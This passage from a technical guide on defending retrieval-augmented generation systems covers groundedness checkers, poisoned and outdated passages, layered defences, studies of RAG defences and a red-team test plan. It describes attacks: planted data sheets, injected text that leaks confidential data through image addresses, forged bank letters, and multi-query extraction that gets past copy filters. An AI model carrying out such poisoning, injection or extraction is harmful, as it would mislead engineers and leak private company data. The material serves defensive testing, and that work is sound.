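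Only 40 of the 135 flags (about 30%) are correct. Of the 865 released answers, 10 (about 1.2%) are still unsupported. The checker has therefore removed most of the bad answers, but a reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag needs four and a half hours, most of it spent on answers that were fine.

In general, if a share π of answers is unsupported, the checker catches a share r of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then

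correct flags = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

unsupported after release = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

With the same checker, the results change as follows:

| Unsupported before the check | Flags that are right | Unsupported after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |

Long answers trigger more false alarms because they contain more claims. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, and errors on different claims are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of answers with five supported claims. The false-alarm rate for single claims can therefore be much lower than the rate users see for whole answers.

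The threshold should depend on what an error costs. If a review costs €2 and a wrong hotel limit costs €20, a review pays for itself when the chance of an error is above 10%. If a wrong pressure rating could cause €50,000 of damage, the break-even point is 0.004%, so an engineer should check practically every answer.

This calculation needs reliable probabilities, which checkers may not provide. Of the claims that Jev rated about 5% likely to be supported, people had labelled 29% as supported. GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide probabilities for its verdicts.

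### Repairing, retrying and declining

The simplest repair is to delete an unsupported claim. But if the checker missed the source for a qualifier such as "except during trade fairs", deleting the qualifier makes a correct answer wrong. The system should therefore check the whole answer again after any repair.

Liu, Chen and colleagues automate this in A2RAG, a system that searches both a knowledge graph and the original text. It accepts an answer only if it passes three tests:

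- *Relevance*: the passages concern the question.
- *Grounding*: the passages support the answer.
- *Adequacy*: the answer resolves the question.

If a test fails, the system rewrites the question to address the failure and searches again. For example, it makes names more precise if the passages were off topic. After a few failed retries, typically two or three, it declines to answer. It can also decline before searching if no document summary resembles the question.

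On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, A2RAG declined to answer 4% of the time. On the harder questions in that set, it averaged 2.7 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for a system that alternates searching and reasoning.

However, Liu, Chen and colleagues never ran A2RAG without the three tests, so we don't know how many errors the tests prevent. Only 32% of its answers exactly matched the expected ones, compared with 34% for a simpler system. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, but the gap between the 96% accepted and the 32% matched suggests that the tests let many wrong answers through. The adequacy test compares the answer only with the question, so it can't detect when the answer leaves out an exception stated in the passages.

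Retries give the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the documents don't contain the answer, the model invents one each time and the checker misses 20% of inventions. If the misses are independent, the chance that an invention gets through in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A system that retries therefore needs a stricter checker than one that declines to answer after the first failed check.

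When the system declines to answer, it can still show the passages it found. If it sends the case to a person, it should show the doubtful claim beside the closest passage. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes this approach, pointing out omissions and unsupported claims so that people can verify a summary.

### Supported answers from bad passages

A groundedness check compares the answer with the retrieved passages but does not test whether those passages are correct. If a poisoned data sheet gives a false pressure rating and the answer repeats it, the answer passes because the source fully supports it. A more accurate checker will approve the answer with more confidence. An answer that repeats an outdated policy passes for the same reason.

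| Answer | Retrieved passage | Is the answer correct? | Groundedness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| €140 a night | Current policy: €140 | Yes | Passes |
| €110 a night | Old policy: €110 | No | Passes |
| 25 bar | Planted data sheet: 25 bar | No | Passes |
| 16 bar, from the model's training | Planted data sheet: 25 bar | Yes | Fails |

In the last row, the check makes the system less safe, because an automatic repair would replace the correct rating with the planted one. The checker therefore needs the metadata from intake as well as the text, to reject a passage that has expired or comes from a source the company doesn't accept on that subject. Lawyers face a similar problem. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited legal authority must be genuine and also apply to the right jurisdiction, date and court.

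Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRAG*, go further and audit the quality of the evidence itself. Their system evaluates medical claims. A language model checks each paper against up to 11 criteria, such as whether the researchers justified the sample size and explained missing data. The paper's weight is

η = q(1 − ρ)

where q is its average score on the criteria that apply and ρ is its overlap with text the system has already counted. A paper that passes eight of ten criteria has a q of 0.8, and a near copy of it adds almost nothing. The system then combines the total weights of supporting papers (H_S), opposing papers (H_R) and neutral ones (H_N):

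score = σ( log((H_S + λ)/(H_R + λ)) − α log(1 + H_N) )

Here σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and α and λ are constants chosen on earlier data. The system accepts a claim if the score passes a threshold, which depends partly on how specific and testable the claim is.

On 100 claims, VERIRAG's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for valid and invalid claims, was between 0.53 and 0.65, which was 10 to 14 points above the next best method. However, only about five of the claims were valid, so one or two decisions can change the score considerably. Calling every claim invalid would score about 0.49, only slightly below VERIRAG's lowest result.

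Mohole and colleagues tested the audit's reliability by comparing two other language models' verdicts on it, which doesn't show that medical experts would agree. The system also works only from the text, and it accepted one false claim because it relied on the paper's description of a chart that didn't support the claim. Someone who invents a study can invent a justification for the sample size too, so the audit is better suited to finding careless research than deliberate poisoning. The pump manufacturer could use a similar checklist for test certificates, covering the laboratory, the test method and the number of valves tested.

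### Gates before other software acts

Belikova and Rykov warn that an unsupported intermediate result can pass into other tools, memory or other agents and turn a small error into a larger failure. Software that receives these results therefore needs its own controls, which should work even if the answer check fails.

A schema check verifies the form of structured output. For example, the expense program might require a city, a number of nights, an amount and a currency. It would reject "about €160" or a negative amount but accept 160, which is a valid number. A separate rule should look up the limit, €140, in the company's own records and reject anything higher. The program should also calculate the total for three nights itself, so the model supplies only the city and the dates.

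Links and images need a separate control because their addresses can carry data. If a hostile passage makes the model include a web image whose address contains confidential text, the user's browser may load the image automatically and send that text to an outside server. The application should remove external images and allow links only to approved sites. For citations, it can build the link from the document's identifier in the index and ignore any address the model writes. A list of approved sites still fails if one of them forwards requests elsewhere.

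Even when sources support an answer, acting on it needs separate authorisation. Suppose a forged supplier letter in the corpus gives new bank details. The letter fully supports the answer "The supplier has changed its account", but a payment based on that answer would go to the attacker. The payment program should check whether this user may make the payment and whether the account matches the company's verified supplier records. For a large payment, a person should confirm the amount and account number that the program will use, since the model's summary of them may be wrong.

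## Combining the controls and testing them

A payment program that compares account numbers with verified records can stop a forged bank letter that got past every earlier control. For some other errors, the system has no later check that can detect them. The order of the controls therefore affects which ones the company needs to test most.

### One request through all the controls

Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to find the maximum pressure of a new valve and enter it in a test plan. Intake has already screened the documents. The request then goes through these steps:

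| Step | What it passes on | What it can miss | What may catch the error later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and cache lookup | The engineer's verified identity, or a stored answer if the permissions match | A stolen password | Quotas and monitoring |
| Search with permission and date filters | Current chunks that the engineer may read | A permission withdrawn this morning | Live permission check |
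| Live permission check and chunk quota | Chunks still permitted and within the quota | A false data sheet | Source comparison |
| Source comparison | Chunks, with conflicts marked | Several sheets with the same false rating | Rule before the action |
| Language model | A draft with citations | A misread figure | Answer check |
| Answer check | Claims that the chunks support | A supported claim from a bad chunk | Rule before the action |
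| Rule before the action | An entry that matches the company's verified records | A false test certificate in those records | The physical test |

A wrong permission label is the hardest error to catch late. If a salary plan is wrongly labelled as open to all staff, every permission check accepts it, the source comparison finds no conflict, and the answer check approves the leaked salary because the file supports it. The source comparison or the rule applied before the action could still catch a false pressure rating. Permissions therefore need the most thorough testing.

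### Why layers can fail together

If each layer misses an attack with probability mᵢ, the chance that the attack gets past all of them is

m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this holds only if the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 20% of attacks let through 0.8% if their failures are independent, but 20% if they all miss the same attacks.

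*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines three layers of defence: a filter at intake, a trust score for retrieved passages, and a vote among three language models from different companies. It cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's planted texts on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. Almost all of the reduction came from the intake filter, which detected the target question copied at the start of each text.

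The researchers then left out the copied question and gave the texts ordinary titles. The filter missed all 500 texts, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without any defence. On HotpotQA the defence made little difference, as the attack succeeded 85% of the time with it and 86% without it.

The other two layers failed together because they judged the same passages. The planted passages resembled each other, which raised their trust scores above those of the genuine ones. When the three models disagreed, the system therefore dropped a genuine passage, because it had the lowest score. In a test where all five passages were planted, agreement among the models averaged 0.96 out of 1 and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Using models from different companies doesn't make their votes independent if they all read the same false text.

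A combination of controls can also look safe because it hardly answers anything. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three layers on UK building regulations. One layer, a provenance filter, admitted passages only from a list of approved documents. Another withheld any answer that it couldn't confirm from the cited evidence. The third checked a knowledge graph and had no measurable effect.

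| Layers in use | Attack succeeded | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Provenance filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Both | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

The system in the last row had the lowest attack success, but it answered fewer attacked questions correctly than the system with no defence. The provenance filter alone was clearly the better choice. The answer check used here was unusually strict, so this result isn't evidence against answer checks in general.

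The filter also covered only passages. The system gave the model short descriptions from the knowledge graph too, and these had no provenance record. In one test, the filter withheld passages from a genuine amendment that wasn't on the approved list, but the amendment's wording still reached the prompt through the descriptions for 14 of 16 questions. Planted text got in the same way.

### Where the controls conflict

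Shared caches save money, but isolation should take priority because only people with identical permissions can safely share answers from restricted documents. Fine-grained permissions therefore cost more, since each additional combination needs its own answer cache.

Strict filters protect the prompt but lower recall. If four filters each keep 95% of the passages a user needs, and their errors are independent, only 81% remain. Lower recall can even help an attacker. For n_p planted passages among the top k, and a search that finds a share r of the genuine ones, Mohanty and colleagues give the planted share as

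ρ = n_p / (n_p + r(k − n_p))

If one passage in five is planted, planted text makes up 20% of the results when the search finds all five. At the fastest search setting, recall was 0.72, which raises the planted share to about 26%. The defence also removed a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions when there was no attack, because the three models worded the same fact differently.

Comparing sources requires retrieving more chunks, which conflicts with a cap on retrieval. An engineer with a quota of 500 new chunks a month can ask 100 questions at five new chunks each, but only 50 at ten. The system could retrieve ten chunks for questions about pressure ratings and other risky figures, and five for the rest. If one question in ten needs ten chunks, the quota lasts for about 91 questions.

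Provenance logs are harder to reconcile with privacy. The log that helps the company trace a poisoned answer and enforce quotas also records that an employee has been reading about parental leave or disciplinary appeals. If nobody can alter the log, it is also difficult to delete a person's data. As a compromise, the company can record document identifiers under a pseudonym and keep the list of real names separately, with access only for investigations. It can then delete a name from that list without altering the log, although an unusual reading pattern may still identify someone. The company can also keep the detailed log for only a short period, such as the 30 days needed to enforce the quota.

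### What to put first in three deployments

| Deployment | First | Next | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal assistant | Permission checks on search, caches and conversation history | Validity dates and prompt deletion | Review of risky documents, chunk quotas |
| Public chatbot | A separate index with only published documents | Limits on requests and spending | Answer checks, monitoring |
| Agent on the open web | Narrow permissions, isolation and approval for risky actions | Separation of web text from private data | Source comparison, search limits |

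For an internal assistant, correct permissions come first because data can leak even without an attacker. Freshness checks come second because outdated policies affect answers to ordinary questions every day. Quotas are less urgent because the users are known employees. If suppliers can upload documents, intake checks need higher priority.

For a public chatbot, the safest measure is to keep confidential documents out of its index. Copying the corpus then does little harm, since anyone can already download the manuals. The company still has to check the chatbot's answers. Nouyep and colleagues cite experiments in which RAG increased unsafe outputs in 8 of 11 models, even with safe documents. If the chatbot gives safety advice about pumps, the answer check should be in place before launch.

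An agent on the open web has no intake stage, so it will eventually read hostile text. The first priority is limiting what that text can make it do. DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), the French government digital directorate's rules for AI coding agents, offers a useful model. It requires that security never depend only on instructions to the AI, that measures to limit the risk of an agent's actions include isolating its environment, and that the agent be unable to alter the logs. For a web agent, isolation should also mean that a session reading unknown websites can't search personnel files or send email freely. Comparing sources comes later because it improves the answer but can't contain an agent that has already followed a hostile instruction.

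### What 118 defence studies measured

Published results are a weak guide to how well these controls will work together. Liu and colleagues searched for studies of RAG defences up to July 2026 and found 8,978 different records. They read 824 papers in full, checked a sample of the records they had excluded, and included 118 studies that tested a defence.

Thirty-two trained annotators coded the studies by what each main experiment measured, regardless of what the paper claimed to protect. Two people coded each study independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement on the main measure was high, with a κ of 0.867, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

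| Main measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Protected wording in answers | 8 |
| Names, phone numbers or other identifiers in answers | 6 |
| Text reconstructed from embeddings or other internal data | 7 |
| A mathematical privacy limit or a change in the model's probabilities | 6 |
| Blocked access or refused answers | 26 |
| Detection that someone had used a document collection | 18 |
| Resistance to poisoning or injection, or correct attribution to sources | 47 |

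Only the 21 studies in the first three rows (17.8%) mainly measured disclosure or reconstruction of content. A defence in another row may still prevent leaks, but its main result doesn't show that. For example, none of the 15 studies coded as concerning copyright or ownership mainly measured whether the model reproduced protected text. Eleven measured whether an owner could detect afterwards that a collection had been used.

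It is hard to tell from a technique's name what it protects. Researchers have tested rewriting retrieved passages as a defence against copying, leaks of personal data, unauthorised access and poisoning. Liu and colleagues tried to predict a study's main measure from its techniques and were right 53% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common category.

Of the 118 studies, 108 (92%) reported that their defence improved protection, 9 reported mixed results and 1 reported a decline. The results were this favourable partly because the tests were easy. The attacker had a single query in 51 studies, no interactive queries in 25 and a fixed series of queries in 31. Only 11 studies let the attacker see the responses and adapt over several queries. Most researchers also tested their own defence against attacks they had set up themselves, and the handling of statistical uncertainty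 was a serious concern in 72 studies.

Studies that measured leaked content directly reported improvements less often. Seven of the eight studies of copied wording reported an improvement, but only three of the six on personal identifiers did. Both groups are small, so a few more studies could easily change these proportions.

### Why "attack success rate" has several meanings

Attack success rates and similar measures appear in 61 of the 118 studies, but they count different events. In one study an attack succeeds when the search returns a planted passage, in another when the answer contains the attacker's false claim, and in a third when the attacker extracts personal data. One set of 100 questions about a valve with a planted rating of 25 bar could therefore produce several rates:

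| Event counted as success | Questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns the planted sheet | 90 | 90% |
| The answer mentions 25 bar | 60 | 60% |
| The answer gives 25 bar and omits the correct 16 bar | 35 | 35% |
| The test plan accepts 25 bar | 5 | 5% |

In a small test with three invented amendments to building rules, all 18 answers presented the false value as current. The success rate was still zero because its definition excluded answers that also mentioned the correct value, even as the older rule. An architect who followed those answers would have used the wrong figure.

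Refusals also make the attack success rate harder to interpret. If a defence refuses 80 of 100 attacked questions and gives the attacker's answer to 5, the rate is 5% of all questions but 25% of the questions it answered. A useful report therefore states what counts as a success and which questions the rate covers, and gives the number of refusals and correct answers beside it. A low success rate for poisoning does not show that the system protects confidentiality, since it can give correct answers by copying out private documents.

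### What a copy filter stops

Liu and colleagues built a testbed to measure several outcomes on the same 192 documents, which came from Wikipedia and scientific papers and had rules about who could read or quote them. People wrote three factual questions about each document, and the attacker never saw these questions. After an attack, the researchers checked how many of the answers appeared in what the system had released.

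One defence was a verbatim-copy filter. It standardises the text of the answer and the protected documents, then removes from the answer any eight-token sequence that also occurs in the documents. A copied passage of 20 tokens contains 13 such sequences, so the filter should catch it. But an answer that says "Lyon: €140" can reveal the hotel limit without copying eight tokens from the policy.

The attacker had three queries and could choose each one after seeing the previous response. These are the results for the model Qwen3-8B:

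| Controls | 20-token copying | Hidden facts recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 45.8–73.3% |
| Copy filter | 0% | 48.3% | 36.7–60.8% |
| Copy filter and an instruction to summarise | 0% | 39.2% | 27.5–50.8% |
| Copy filter and permission check | 0% | 22.5% | 13.3–31.7% |

The filter eliminated long copies, but even with the filter on, the attacker had recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts after three queries. The figure was 3.3% after one query and 5.0% after two, so a test that stopped after two queries would have made the system look safe.

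The results for the three-query attack come from only 40 retrieved documents, and the first two confidence intervals overlap. These results don't establish whether the filter reduced the recovery of facts, or by how much. In a separate comparison, human raters found substantial recovery in 18 of 36 answers without the filter and 7 of 36 with it, so the filter probably helps somewhat.

With the filter, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the hidden facts from Wikipedia articles and 24.4% from scientific papers. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The automatic scoring detected only about half of the cases where people saw some recovery, so the true figures could be higher. The rate in a company's own system will probably differ from 48.3%, but the company should still expect facts to leak after exact copying has stopped.

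Copy filters are still useful for licensed books and other texts whose wording needs protection, but their design affects how much copying they catch. A simpler filter that didn't standardise the text missed 96% of successful copying attempts when the attacker had the model insert separators. When the attacker spread the copying over four turns, the filter that standardised the text missed 3% to 8% of successful attempts, and a version that compared the whole session with the source missed none.

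In ordinary use, the filter fired on 7% to 17% of answers, depending on the model, and lowered the quality scores of 4% to 5% of answers. It can also remove a quotation that the user needs to verify a claim, so the company should exempt documents that the user is allowed to quote.

### A test plan for a deployment

The pump manufacturer can turn these lessons into five tests. It should run them on a separate copy of the system, because a false pressure rating planted in the live index could mislead an engineer.

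| Test | Measure | Baseline without the control | Effect on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker documents for each tenant | Markers that appear in another tenant's answers, cache or memory | Same questions with permission checks and separate caches off | Permitted documents that users can no longer find; cost of extra caches |
| Cross-tenant probes | Probes that bring a forbidden chunk into the prompt | Same probes with the permission filter off | Recall and delay for authorised questions |
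| Multi-query tests with pooled accounts | New chunks and hidden facts recovered by all accounts together | Same attack with quotas and copy filter off | Users who reach their quota; answers the filter damages |
| Planted false and expired documents | False or outdated answers, refusals and correct answers | Same documents with source and date checks off | Genuine documents removed; accuracy on normal questions |
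| Known unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that the checker approves | All of them reach the user | Correct answers flagged or delayed |

A marker should be an invented fact that the model can't know from training. For example, a finance document could state that "Project Heron" will cost €4,137,000. Testers then look for the project's name and the amount in other departments' answers, including paraphrased ones. They should also search caches, memories and logs, and repeat the questions in a new session. Cross-tenant probes instead use realistic documents and measure what enters the prompt, because the model may receive a forbidden chunk without mentioning it.

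One person should run the multi-query test both from a single account and from a group of ten, to show how much pooling accounts weakens the quotas. Testers should record the results after 1, 3, 10 and 100 queries, since a leak may appear only after several attempts. If the company uses privacy budgets, testers should also check that pooled accounts can't exceed the total budget, because a per-account limit understates the combined leakage.

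Testers should include a single well-written false document as well as a group of five, because some filters detect only groups. The expired documents should include an old policy uploaded again with today's date. To test the answer check, testers can take 200 correct answers and introduce one error into each, such as a changed figure or a missing exception. They should mix these with 200 unchanged answers to measure false alarms.

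The baseline shows whether the attack works at all. If none of 300 probes leaks with the permission filter on or off, the test doesn't show whether the filter works. Testing every combination of controls, as He did, takes eight runs for three controls and 64 for six. Testing the full system and then switching off one control at a time takes seven runs for six controls, but it can miss problems that appear only when two controls fail together.

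A result of zero leaks also needs an upper limit. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. At 95% confidence, a leak rate as high as about 1% is still possible after 300 probes without a leak, and about 0.1% after 3,000. The rule slightly overestimates the limit for small samples. For example, none of the 15 copyright studies mainly measured reproduced text, so the rule gives a limit of 20%, while Liu and colleagues report an exact limit of 18.1%.

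The rule applies only if the probes are independent. If testers write 30 questions and reword each one ten times, they have 300 probes but perhaps little more evidence than 30 would give, and 30 probes without a leak still allow a leak rate of up to 10%. The limit also applies only to the kind of probe they used. An attacker looks for the weakest point instead of choosing questions at random, so a thousand harmless results from a fixed list can't rule out a successful new attack. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each control against an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its secrets. The manufacturer could give a tester the full design and a week to try to extract Project Heron's budget using an engineering account.
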